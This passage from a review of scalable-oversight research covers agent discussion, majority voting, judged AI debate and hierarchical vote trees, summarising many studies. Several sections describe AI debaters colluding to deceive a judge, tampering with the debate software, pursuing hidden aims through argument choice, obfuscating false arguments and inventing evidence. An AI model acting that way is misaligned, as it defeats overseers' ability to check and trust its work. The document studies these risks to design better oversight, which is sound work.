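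Group accuracy was about the same after discussion as after solo revision. With thirty agents on GSM-Hard, the vote was right 26.4% of the time after discussion and 28.2% after solo revision, up from about 10% in the first round. On the other two benchmarks, the two conditions differed by less than one percentage point. These GSM-Hard scores are less than half of those in *The Cost of Consensus*, which tested the same model on the same questions with a third as many agents. The prompts probably explain the difference, since the scaling-law study required agents to answer before reasoning, while *The Cost of Consensus* required them to reason first. The scaling-law results may therefore apply less well to agents that reason before answering.

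Agreement also became less informative. On GSM-Hard, 47% of the groups were unanimous after discussion, and 26% of all groups were unanimous and wrong, so more than half of the unanimous verdicts were mistakes. After solo revision, only 12% were unanimous, and about a quarter of those were wrong.

### Predicting thirty agents from five

The scaling law is most useful to an overseer for predicting the effective number for large groups from a pilot on small groups. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted c and β to groups of two, three and five agents and predicted the effective number for groups of seven to thirty. The average error was 5.5% for Qwen, 5.8% for Ministral and 11.9% for Llama.

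The older Kish formula accounts for much of this success. With β fixed at 0, which gives the plain Kish formula, the errors were 8.3%, 6.6% and 14.1%. β matters mainly for agents that work on open-ended numeric answers without contact. The paper's fit statistics are above 0.99 for most conditions, but they are less impressive than its forecasts because the fitted quantity is the effective number divided by N. For any group that mostly agrees, that ratio falls steeply toward 1/N whatever the exact formula.

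The forecast was much worse for groups that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral, with an average error of 27%. These were also the only groups in which the researchers raised the ceiling. Mixing lowered c from 0.85 to 0.54 on MMLU-Hard, which implies a ceiling of 1.9 effective agents instead of 1.2, but thirty mixed agents reached only 1.34. Copies of the larger Qwen model that discussed their answers were even closer to a single agent, with a c of 0.96 on MMLU-Hard. The reasoning model's c was 1.00, partly because it answered 87.2% of the questions correctly on its own, and agents that are nearly always right will nearly always agree.

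The pilot predicts variety but does not directly measure accuracy, so a company would still have to check on past programs whether its reviewers agree because they are right. To limit costs, Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest using three to five agents that each revise their own answers alone when a single agent is right more than half the time, and about ten on harder tasks. Discussion did not significantly improve accuracy at any group size.

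### Peers multiplied by rounds

A mathematical model in the same paper explains why the ceiling appears. Suppose each agent that holds a minority answer reads k others, and each of those that holds the most common answer converts it with probability α. After t rounds of revision, agreement that began at ρ₀ has grown to about

1 − (1 − ρ₀) × (1 − α)^(k × t).

The number of peers each agent reads (k) and the number of rounds enter the formula only as a product, so reading four peers for three rounds should have the same effect as reading two for six. With a starting agreement of 0.8 and an α of 0.05, reading four peers for three rounds raises agreement to 0.89. In a group of thirty where everyone reads everyone else, k is 29, and two rounds raise agreement to 0.99. The formula doesn't include the total number of agents, so a group of thirty in which everyone reads two others should converge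 no faster than a small group with the same rule.

The experiments fit this prediction reasonably well when agents revise at least twice. On GSM-Hard with thirty agents, agreement was between 0.59 and 0.63 both with four peers for three rounds and with two peers for six rounds. With a single round the prediction was less accurate, and it was about three times less accurate when agents began far apart than when they began close together.

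However, the conversion rate varied with group size. On GSM-Hard, the estimated chance that one right peer converts a wrong agent was 6.2% in groups of five and 1.4% in groups of thirty. If all its peers were right, a wrong agent would therefore switch about 23% of the time in a group of five and 34% in a group of thirty. Reading seven times as many messages raised the rate of correction by only half. This is the main way group size could affect the threshold p*, and the effect is modest.

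### What unanimity is worth after discussion

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, followed discussions for longer. Three copies of one model discussed questions on knowledge, moral judgment and safety, while a control group reflected alone for the same number of rounds. The researchers tested three open-weight models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. Most discussions lasted three rounds, but those on a subset of 600 questions lasted twelve.

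The effective number of agents was computed from the correlation between their errors, so different wrong answers did not inflate it. On questions where the three agents had not all agreed at first, groups that discussed for twelve rounds were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent agents, depending on the model, while groups whose agents reflected alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. By then, 94–99% of the discussing groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the others.

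Most discussions confirmed the first vote. When a group began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, it chose the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points over the initial vote for two models and by 0.5 points for the third, though that smaller gain is uncertain. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after discussion than after solo reflection. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a larger difference with five agents on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions. Agents unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions after discussion, compared with 2.4% when the five answered independently.

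A company that sends split votes to a stronger reviewer will have hardly any to send after a discussion. It should record the first-round votes, before the reviewers read one another's reviews, and use those to decide which programs need a second opinion.

Reading the transcript is a poor substitute for the independent votes lost when agents discuss. Batra and colleagues took agents that were about to change their answer and made them answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% already gave the answer they would eventually settle on, compared with 22.3% of agents that changed their answer while reflecting alone. A persuaded agent may therefore write its explanation after it has already decided. The reasoning in the other agents' messages still mattered, accounting for 69% of their influence on the same model, while their bare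 answers accounted for the rest.

All of this evidence comes from groups of three. It shows that discussion can leave three agents with about as much independent judgment as one, but not whether a group of nine would keep more of its independence.

### Evidence that discussion helps

Other experiments had more favorable results for discussion. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested published discussion methods on 13 datasets with nine models. The table compares three of its results for text questions, averaged over seven datasets. The discussing groups had three copies of the model, and the voting groups used five independent answers.

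| Model | One agent | Five answers and a vote | Three agents in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% |

Discussion beat a single agent for every model and beat voting for four of the five, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. With at most 500 questions per dataset, differences that small are near the limit of what the test can detect, but most of them favor discussion. The gains were largest in mathematics, where the larger Qwen model went from 79.8% to 84.2% on a set of competition problems, although voting alone had already raised it to 82.8%. The one method that assigned agents opposing roles did worse than the single agent for every model in the table, and scored only 38.2% with Llama3.1-8B.

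Li and colleagues also conclude that adding agents generally improves accuracy, while adding rounds brings little. In the table above, the gain cannot come from stronger models joining the group, since every agent in a group is a copy of the same model. The researchers also found that mixing different models mostly did not help, which again suggests that the gain comes from the number of agents. But a larger group casts more votes too, so only a comparison with a group of the same size that votes without discussion can show whether the discussion contributed anything.

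In *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), several agents respond to prompts designed to elicit harmful content, then read each other's responses and revise their own. Discussion alone reduced the share of unsafe responses, counted across all agents and rounds, by up to 17.7% on HarmBench, a standard collection of such prompts.

The share of unsafe responses can fall as a group grows even if no agent influences any other. If three agents each respond unsafely 30% of the time and two agents that do so 5% of the time join them, the average drops from 30% to 20%. A lower share with five agents than with three is therefore evidence that discussion helps only if the added agents are no safer on their own than the original three. The measure also ignores usefulness, so a group whose discussion led it to refuse every request would get a perfect score.

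### When agents know different things

The case for discussion is strongest when each agent holds part of the evidence. For example, one code reviewer may have the server logs and another the database settings, and only someone who knows both can tell that the program exposes passwords. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all agents see the same material, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer. Discussion can then help only by making the agents think more, which they could also do alone.

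In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask when a correct minority can win over a wrong majority. In their model, each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement. An agent in the minority hides its view with probability h and states the majority's answer instead, which it then comes to believe with probability u. If it speaks up, the visible disagreement leads agents to reconsider, which corrects beliefs at a net rate g.

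Suppose that nearly everyone is wrong. In each round the few right agents shrink by a factor of h × u, because some hide their view and then abandon it, and grow by a factor of (1 − h) × g, because others speak up. The minority grows only if h is below

h* = g / (g + u).

When g is 0.6 and u is 0.5, this critical rate is about 55%. If correct agents hide their view more often than that, a small correct minority disappears.

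Discussion can bury a correct minority only when each agent sees at least three others, so in a group where every agent sees all the others, the danger begins at four members. This is one of the few thresholds in the literature on discussion that depends on the number of agents. An agent with one partner sees no majority, so a single correct statement cannot be outnumbered. Pairs are therefore safer in this respect, but not necessarily more reliable overall.

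The researchers estimated these rates from the conversations of nine language models on tasks that split the clues among the agents. On their own task and on two of three outside benchmarks, discussion helped less when models hid dissent more often relative to their critical rate. The gains were large on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out one option and so gives its holder a solid reason to object. They were small on the other two benchmarks, where a single clue was weaker evidence. Agents hid dissent less often when told to answer honestly and more often when told to value cohesion.

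Reasoning models withheld less information but gained less from discussion, because they adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share only evidence that supported their own choice. Turning their reasoning off increased the gain. Groups also recovered from wrong majorities more often than the predictive model estimated, and they did so when an agent revealed a hidden clue. Revealing such clues is the main reason to hold the discussion, but the predictive model accounts only for whether statements are right.

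Agents that each hold part of the evidence may fail to combine it through discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B the same four facts favoring a wrong candidate and divided the facts favoring the right one among them. The agents picked the right candidate 18.2% of the time after discussion, compared with 1.0% for thirty independent votes on the partial evidence. Guessing among the four candidates would have been right 25% of the time. Only 6% of the discussions brought out every private fact. A single agent given all the facts in one prompt was right 92.5% of the time.

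## Debate before a judge

Debate before a judge gives agents a reason to expose one another's mistakes, because an agent wins by persuading the judge that its opponent is wrong. Agents in a discussion have no particular reason to do so.

### The game and its central claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through a debate game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The judge's verdicts serve as the reward in training, and the game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss.

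The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, agents that play well will tell the truth. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to settle whether the claim holds for each kind of question and judge.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali looks better until the first agent points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The second agent replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters thought would decide the question, not every argument for and against the two places.

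To see how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If both sides play perfectly, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Suppose the question is how many primes are among the numbers of up to 100 binary digits. One agent states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for one of the halves must be false too, and the opponent says which. They repeat this on the disputed half about 100 times, until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

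An early experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six chosen by the debaters. For the 88.9% result, the agent arguing for a false digit had to commit to that digit in advance. Without this requirement, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%.

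### Opposition and the judge's competence

The theorem requires two debaters with opposing interests, and adding more debaters does not strengthen its guarantee. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for acting honestly, but saw that the agents could then agree on false statements that sounded consistent. The debaters must also be about equally strong, or one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Using the same model for both sides meets this requirement.

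The judge must also be able to settle the last disputed statement. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. They do not know whether people are above that threshold. A person who already believes a falsehood may reject every argument against it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer, but judges who already held mainstream beliefs benefited most.

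Opposing debaters may not help a judge who can't check what they say. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, model a debate in which debaters can say anything without penalty and care only about winning. One stable outcome is that the messages carry no information about the answer, so the judge does no better than without them. This is a worst case, and they acknowledge that other studies have found informative debates. The outcome is also hard to sustain when the judge can check the final statement, because an honest debater would then gain by steering the debate to that statement.

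Chen and colleagues also had pairs of different models look for mistakes in AI-written answers. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone, on a scale that gives extra weight to finding errors. Debaters often invented evidence or made overconfident claims. The only version that beat the stronger model on average asked debaters to supply missing evidence and concede good points.

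### More than two debaters

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate with many agents, in which a new pair makes the statements at each step and the judge picks a winner from each pair. Later agents have no stake in defending a lie or mistake that another agent made earlier, whereas a liar in a two-agent debate has to keep defending its story.

Judging is harder with many agents, however. An amateur can see who won a game of Go by counting the score but can't tell which moves in the middle were mistakes, and judging a many-agent debate is more like the second task. The many-agent game is also harder to solve. For two players with opposing interests, a computer can find the best strategies from a table of payoffs in polynomial time. With three or more players, the problem belongs to PPAD, a larger class that computer scientists believe is harder. The most impressive results in training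 game-playing systems had also come from two-player games.

If researchers overcame these difficulties, the many-agent game might be stronger than two-agent debate. It can imitate any two-agent debate by giving agents on the same side the same score, and Irving and colleagues knew of no natural way to do the reverse. This doesn't establish a minimum number of debaters or imply that five would be better than three.

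### Repeating the debate

An overseer can keep two debaters, run the debate several times and take a majority vote over the verdicts, as theorists routinely do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a protocol in which an honest debater with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, whatever its opponent does, and a false claim wins at most 40% of the time. With enough repetitions, the overseer can bring these rates as close to 100% and 0% as it likes.

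The vote over verdicts follows the same formula as a vote among independent agents, with p replaced by q, the probability that one debate on a particular question leads the judge to the truth. Seventeen debates raise reliability from 60% to about 80% if q is 0.6, and lower it from 40% to about 20% if q is 0.4. Repetition therefore helps only on questions where q is above one half. Even if q averages more than one half over many questions, a long series of debates, like a large vote among copies of one model, settles on the wrong answer to every question where q is below one half.

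A judge's random lapses of attention cancel out over many debates, but a systematic bias does not, because it affects every debate. Suppose a judge believes that code with thorough comments is safe, and so wrongly approves a well-commented program that exposes passwords in most debates about it. Further debates repeat the same arguments in new words, and the majority verdict becomes more certain to be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover judges whose answers vary at random but leave open what happens when a judge is consistently wrong on some questions.

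Human judges do have biases of this kind. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or a favorable fact placed early to anchor the judge. These manipulative styles moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The study used only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

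On a close question, a drop of 8.6 points is enough to make repeating the debate lower accuracy instead of raising it. If judges would find the truth in 55% of fair debates, a vote over 17 of them is right 66% of the time, but only 38% of the time if the liar's style lowers the judges' rate to 46.4%. The effects might cancel if both sides used the same style, but the experiment manipulated only one side at a time.

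### Adding judges

Several judges can help where repeated verdicts from one judge cannot, if the judges have different biases. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as one remedy for people's tendency to believe what they want to believe.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels of three to seven judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

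| Human judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Panel with a weighted vote, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The panels gained 19.5 points and the single judges gained 16.3, so most of the improvement came from the debate itself. The panels' final score is also about what the jury theorem predicts. If independent judges are each right 57.6% of the time, a majority vote is right 61% of the time in groups of three and 66% in groups of seven.

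No form of voting or deliberation significantly raised the accuracy of AI panels, even as the number of judges increased. A single debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. When similar judges deliberated, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority adopted the right one, even when the correct minority was more confident. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. A company whose AI judges deliberate should therefore use a mix of models.

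### Experiments with a fixed number of debaters

Most recent experiments on judged debate hold the number of agents constant and vary the rules or the models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked whether debate gives a weak judge a better signal for rewarding a stronger model. A proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In debate, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree and gave reasons, and the judge then labeled the solution correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

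The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the claims for themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
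| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are a small basis for a general rule. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt, since a simpler prompt cut the first figure to 7.3 points.

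In their main comparisons, Elasky and colleagues used one proposer and at most one critic. To test whether debate helps because of the opposition or just the extra participant, they also gave the judge two independent proposers on the code tasks, each arguing for a solution. This used as much computation as a debate, but the second proposer did not close the gap with debate. Rebuttals added little, since judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate 94–99% of the time. For a company checking AI-written code, the cheapest useful arrangement may therefore be one critic and one judge, once a test on past programs has shown that the critic is better than the judge.

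Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, kept two expert models and one weaker judge and changed what the experts were trying to do. They collected 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts was right. In debate, each expert defended its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the experts looked for the specific point on which they differed, and each could adopt the other's answer. The overall accuracy was:

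| Arrangement | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two experts' separate arguments, no exchange | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set. Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random.

Disagreement resolution compares less favorably with the better expert alone, which was right on 64.6% of the questions. An overseer who knew which expert was better could have done slightly better by ignoring the exchange. The judge also contributed little, since the experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. This makes the method close to the discussions without a judge in the previous section, with the same danger that the agents settle on a wrong answer. Stronger judges did about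 three points better with debate than with disagreement resolution. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are honest, which an overseer may need to find out.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) rated many models of varying strength as judges and as debaters on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead wins about 10 games in 11. Models with greater general ability were better judges but not better debaters, which is encouraging for oversight. When the overseen system was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, the paper estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The estimates for three other oversight games were 9.4–13.5%, but random players almost never win those games.

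Engels and colleagues used two debaters and one judge throughout. Among these experiments, only Carro and colleagues' varied the number of judges. None put three or more opposing debaters before a judge, so the break-even number of debaters has not been measured.

### How much the judge must read

Human judgment is expensive, so theorists count how much of it a debate uses. The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and the judge does far less work than either. One debater writes out every step of a long argument, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

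When human answers vary at random, the judge may still need many repeated answers about the disputed step. The number grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly the final conclusion reacts to small changes in those answers. With K equal to 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million samples. The theorem describes how the judge's work grows with the length of the argument, and its constants would have to be far smaller before anyone could use the protocol as written.

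Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when one side plays honestly and well. They show that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits.

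One debater writes down the output of every gate in a circuit of s gates, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the name of that gate, which takes log₂(s) bits, and three more bits for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. The judge therefore reads 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates and 33 bits for one of about a billion.

Their main theorem is that the problems efficient debate can settle are exactly those for which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information for each input length. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂(n) of them. The proof counts the different bits the judge could ever read, so extra debaters would not lower this minimum.

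These results assume that the judge never misreads a bit and always knows how to check a gate. They show that a competent judge needs to read very little, but reading only 23 bits does not remove a judge's bias.

### Debaters who cooperate and arguments nobody can check

Debate also fails if the debaters cooperate. Engels and colleagues note that their experiments assume the agents compete, whereas advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge. The zero-sum reward is the main defense, since an agent that exposes a joint lie wins. Irving and colleagues worry that a strong enough system could tamper with the debate software so that both sides win. Adding debaters makes collusion harder if any one of them might expose it, but copies of one model may all make the same choice.

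Debaters can also influence a judge while arguing for the right answer. They often have several true arguments to choose from, and their choice can carry information that has nothing to do with the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* proves that, in one protocol, the total amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if each round reveals little. Longer debates therefore give a debater with a hidden aim more opportunity to pursue it.

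A different problem arises when a false argument is too complicated for anyone to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate about a large code change should work. The reviewing agent claims that one function returns a wrong value, the coding agent appeals to a library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge only has to check the version number. But a dishonest coding agent could divide its claim that the program is safe into a hundred technical claims, one of them false, that are all very hard to check. Both agents may know that there is a flaw somewhere, yet the honest one can't find it. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which has appeared in earlier experiments. Extra opponents would help little if finding the flaw takes more computation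 than all of them have.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover divides the main claim into smaller ones, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither agent can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so a prover gains nothing by making its argument impossible to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as a dishonest prover uses.

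The protocol rejects some correct arguments because it requires the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. An argument that requires all of a hundred claims to be true is not stable. If the estimator gives each claim a probability of 99%, and the claims are independent, the conclusion has a probability of only 37%. The 2026 revision corrects a faulty definition of stability in an earlier version of the main proof.

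### Evidence that overlaps

Debate follows one line of argument at a time, but many judgments depend on combining several pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that one agent summarize the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They note that this works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work otherwise.

Correlated evidence is hard for a judge to weigh. Suppose the judge sees ten reports that a program is safe, each twice as likely to appear if the program is safe as if it is not. Together they favor safety by 1,024 to 1 if they are independent, but by only 2 to 1 if all ten rely on the same faulty test. A debater can therefore show that every report is accurate and still leave the judge far too confident. The opponent has to challenge the assumption of independence, and the judge then has to estimate how much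 the reports overlap, which may be harder than checking any one of them.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that debate may fail when AI agents produce the evidence that a new AI system is safe. Agents that share weights, training data and methods are likely to make related mistakes, and they can produce far more research than people can compare. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues see no good solution among existing oversight methods. A company can estimate how much its code reviewers' mistakes overlap by testing them on a few hundred programs with known faults, but nobody has a comparable set of advanced AI systems known to be safe or unsafe.

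## Votes passed up a hierarchy

A script can count a thousand verdicts, but an AI agent that weighs the reasons behind them can read only a limited amount of text. Large groups therefore need layers, in which small teams report to intermediate agents and each intermediate agent passes one report up.

### How much one agent can read

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on AI agents that design rockets, reports that current leading models have windows of 128,000 to more than a million tokens. If each review takes 2,000 tokens, an agent with the smallest of these windows can combine at most 64 reviews, whatever the company's budget. To combine more, the company must shorten the reviews or add a layer to the hierarchy.

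The practical limit is often much lower. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes the hard limit from the effective context window, beyond which a model's reasoning gets worse. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) measured the decline in gpt-oss-20b, a small model with a window of about 131,000 tokens, by having it keep a running account balance one transaction at a time. Excluding percentage fees, which carry earlier mistakes forward, it got 2.1% of transactions wrong when it had read fewer than 2,000 tokens and 68.2% when it had read more than 36,000.

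In a separate test, 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text had no measurable effect on the model's arithmetic, but a quarter of its replies then left out the answer line the instructions required. Long input seems to do the most harm when the model has to use what it has read, as an agent does when it combines reviews.

### A tree of majority votes

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyzes a tree of majority votes. Each agent at the bottom judges the program on its own. The agents report in groups of b, an odd number, and each group's node passes the majority verdict up. Those nodes report in groups of b to the nodes above them, and so on until one verdict remains. With b = 5, three layers of nodes combine the verdicts of 125 agents, and each node reads only five reports.

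Reports lose information on the way up the hierarchy, because a summary can be vague or the next node can misread it. The fidelity γ measures how much information survives. A verdict arrives reversed with probability (1 − γ)/2, so no verdicts are reversed at γ = 1, and on average one in five is reversed at γ = 0.6.

An agent with accuracy p has a signal of 2p − 1, which is 0 if it guesses at random and 1 if it is always right. Sending a verdict multiplies its signal by γ.

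A majority vote then strengthens the signal. Suppose the reports are only slightly better than coin tosses. One report changes the outcome only when the other b − 1 split evenly, which happens with probability C(b − 1, (b − 1)/2) / 2^(b − 1). Each of the b reports adds its signal in those cases, so the majority's signal is m times as strong as that of one report, where

m = b × C(b − 1, (b − 1)/2) / 2^(b − 1).

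With three reports, the other two split half the time, so m = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. With five, m = 5 × 6/16 = 1.875.

Shared errors weaken the effect. Liu and colleagues use the common-vote model, in which all b reports carry the same vote with probability ρ, and the majority then adds nothing. Each layer therefore multiplies a weak signal by

gain = γ × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × m].

The multiplier shrinks as the signal grows, since no majority can be more than 100% accurate. If the gain is at most 1, every layer therefore weakens the signal, and the verdict at the top of a deep tree approaches a coin toss however accurate the agents at the bottom are. If the gain exceeds 1, a weak signal grows toward a fixed point, the accuracy at which the losses in the reports cancel the benefit of voting. Deep trees settle there from any starting accuracy above 50%.

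### The minimum number of reports

The tree has a critical group size, unlike a vote of independent agents counted by a script. With γ = 0.6 and independent errors, nodes that read three reports fail because their gain, 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, is below 1. Nodes that read five have a gain of 1.125 and succeed. With ρ = 0.4, the gain from five reports falls to 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 1.875) = 0.915, so the minimum rises to seven.

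| Reports per node b | Gain, ρ = 0 | Deep tree settles at | Gain, ρ = 0.4 | Deep tree settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 50% | 0.78 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 85.0% | 0.92 | 50% |
| 7 | 1.31 | 94.3% | 1.03 | 65.7% |
| 9 | 1.48 | 97.3% | 1.13 | 78.7% |

A tree with the minimum number of reports per node can still be less accurate than a single agent. If agents are right 70% of the time and ρ = 0.4, a deep tree with seven reports per node settles at 65.7% accuracy. It needs nine reports per node to avoid this loss.

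Accuracy can also rise slowly from layer to layer. With γ = 0.6 and independent errors, 25 agents that are each right 70% of the time reach only 73.3% after two layers of five. A single node that read all 25 reports, with the same losses in transmission, would be right 89.1% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the best rule with access to every report does at least as well as any hierarchy. The layers lose some accuracy even when messages are perfect. If nine such agents vote in groups of three, four wrong votes can beat five right ones when two groups have two wrong votes each. With perfect messages, this hierarchy is right 88.0% of the time, compared with 90.1% for a plain vote.

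*Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) traces the threshold for independent errors to John von Neumann's work on building reliable computers from unreliable parts. Von Neumann considered gates that take the majority of three inputs and sometimes err, and found that errors overwhelm a deep circuit once each gate errs one time in six. A fidelity of 0.6 means one error in five, which is too many for three inputs but below the 23.3% limit for five.

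The minimum depends heavily on fidelity and correlation:

| Fidelity γ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 323 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 57 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

A correlation of 0.4 is close to the average Kohli measured across nine different models, and 0.95 is typical of the Qwen3 copies that Yang, Hou and Yang sampled.

The context window also sets a maximum report length. If a node with a 128,000-token window needs 323 reports, each can be at most 396 tokens long. If somewhat longer reports raised the fidelity to 0.8, the node would need only 57, and each could be up to 2,245 tokens long. If no report length satisfies both limits, no tree of that kind works.

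### Beating one agent on the same budget

A company could also spend the whole budget on one agent that thinks for longer. Liu and colleagues assume that a single agent's signal grows in proportion to its computation raised to a power e, the compute exponent. A tree with L layers has N = b^L agents at the bottom and multiplies a weak signal by gain^L, which equals N^s, where

s = log(gain) / log(b).

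While signals are weak, a growing tree can overtake the single agent only if the organization exponent s exceeds e, or equivalently, only if the gain exceeds b^e.

Suppose an agent is right 55% of the time, a signal of 0.1, and e is 0.2, so that doubling its computation strengthens its signal by 15%. With 625 times the computation, its signal is 0.1 × 625^0.2 = 0.36, and it is right 68.1% of the time. A tree of 625 of the original agents in four layers of five, with γ = 0.6 and independent errors, has an organization exponent of 0.07 and is right 57.9% of the time. This is better than one of the original agents but worse than the single agent with 625 times the computation. With perfect messages, the exponent is 0.39 and the tree is right 93.9% of the time. These figures leave out the tokens used for reports, which raise the budget a tree needs to overtake a single agent.

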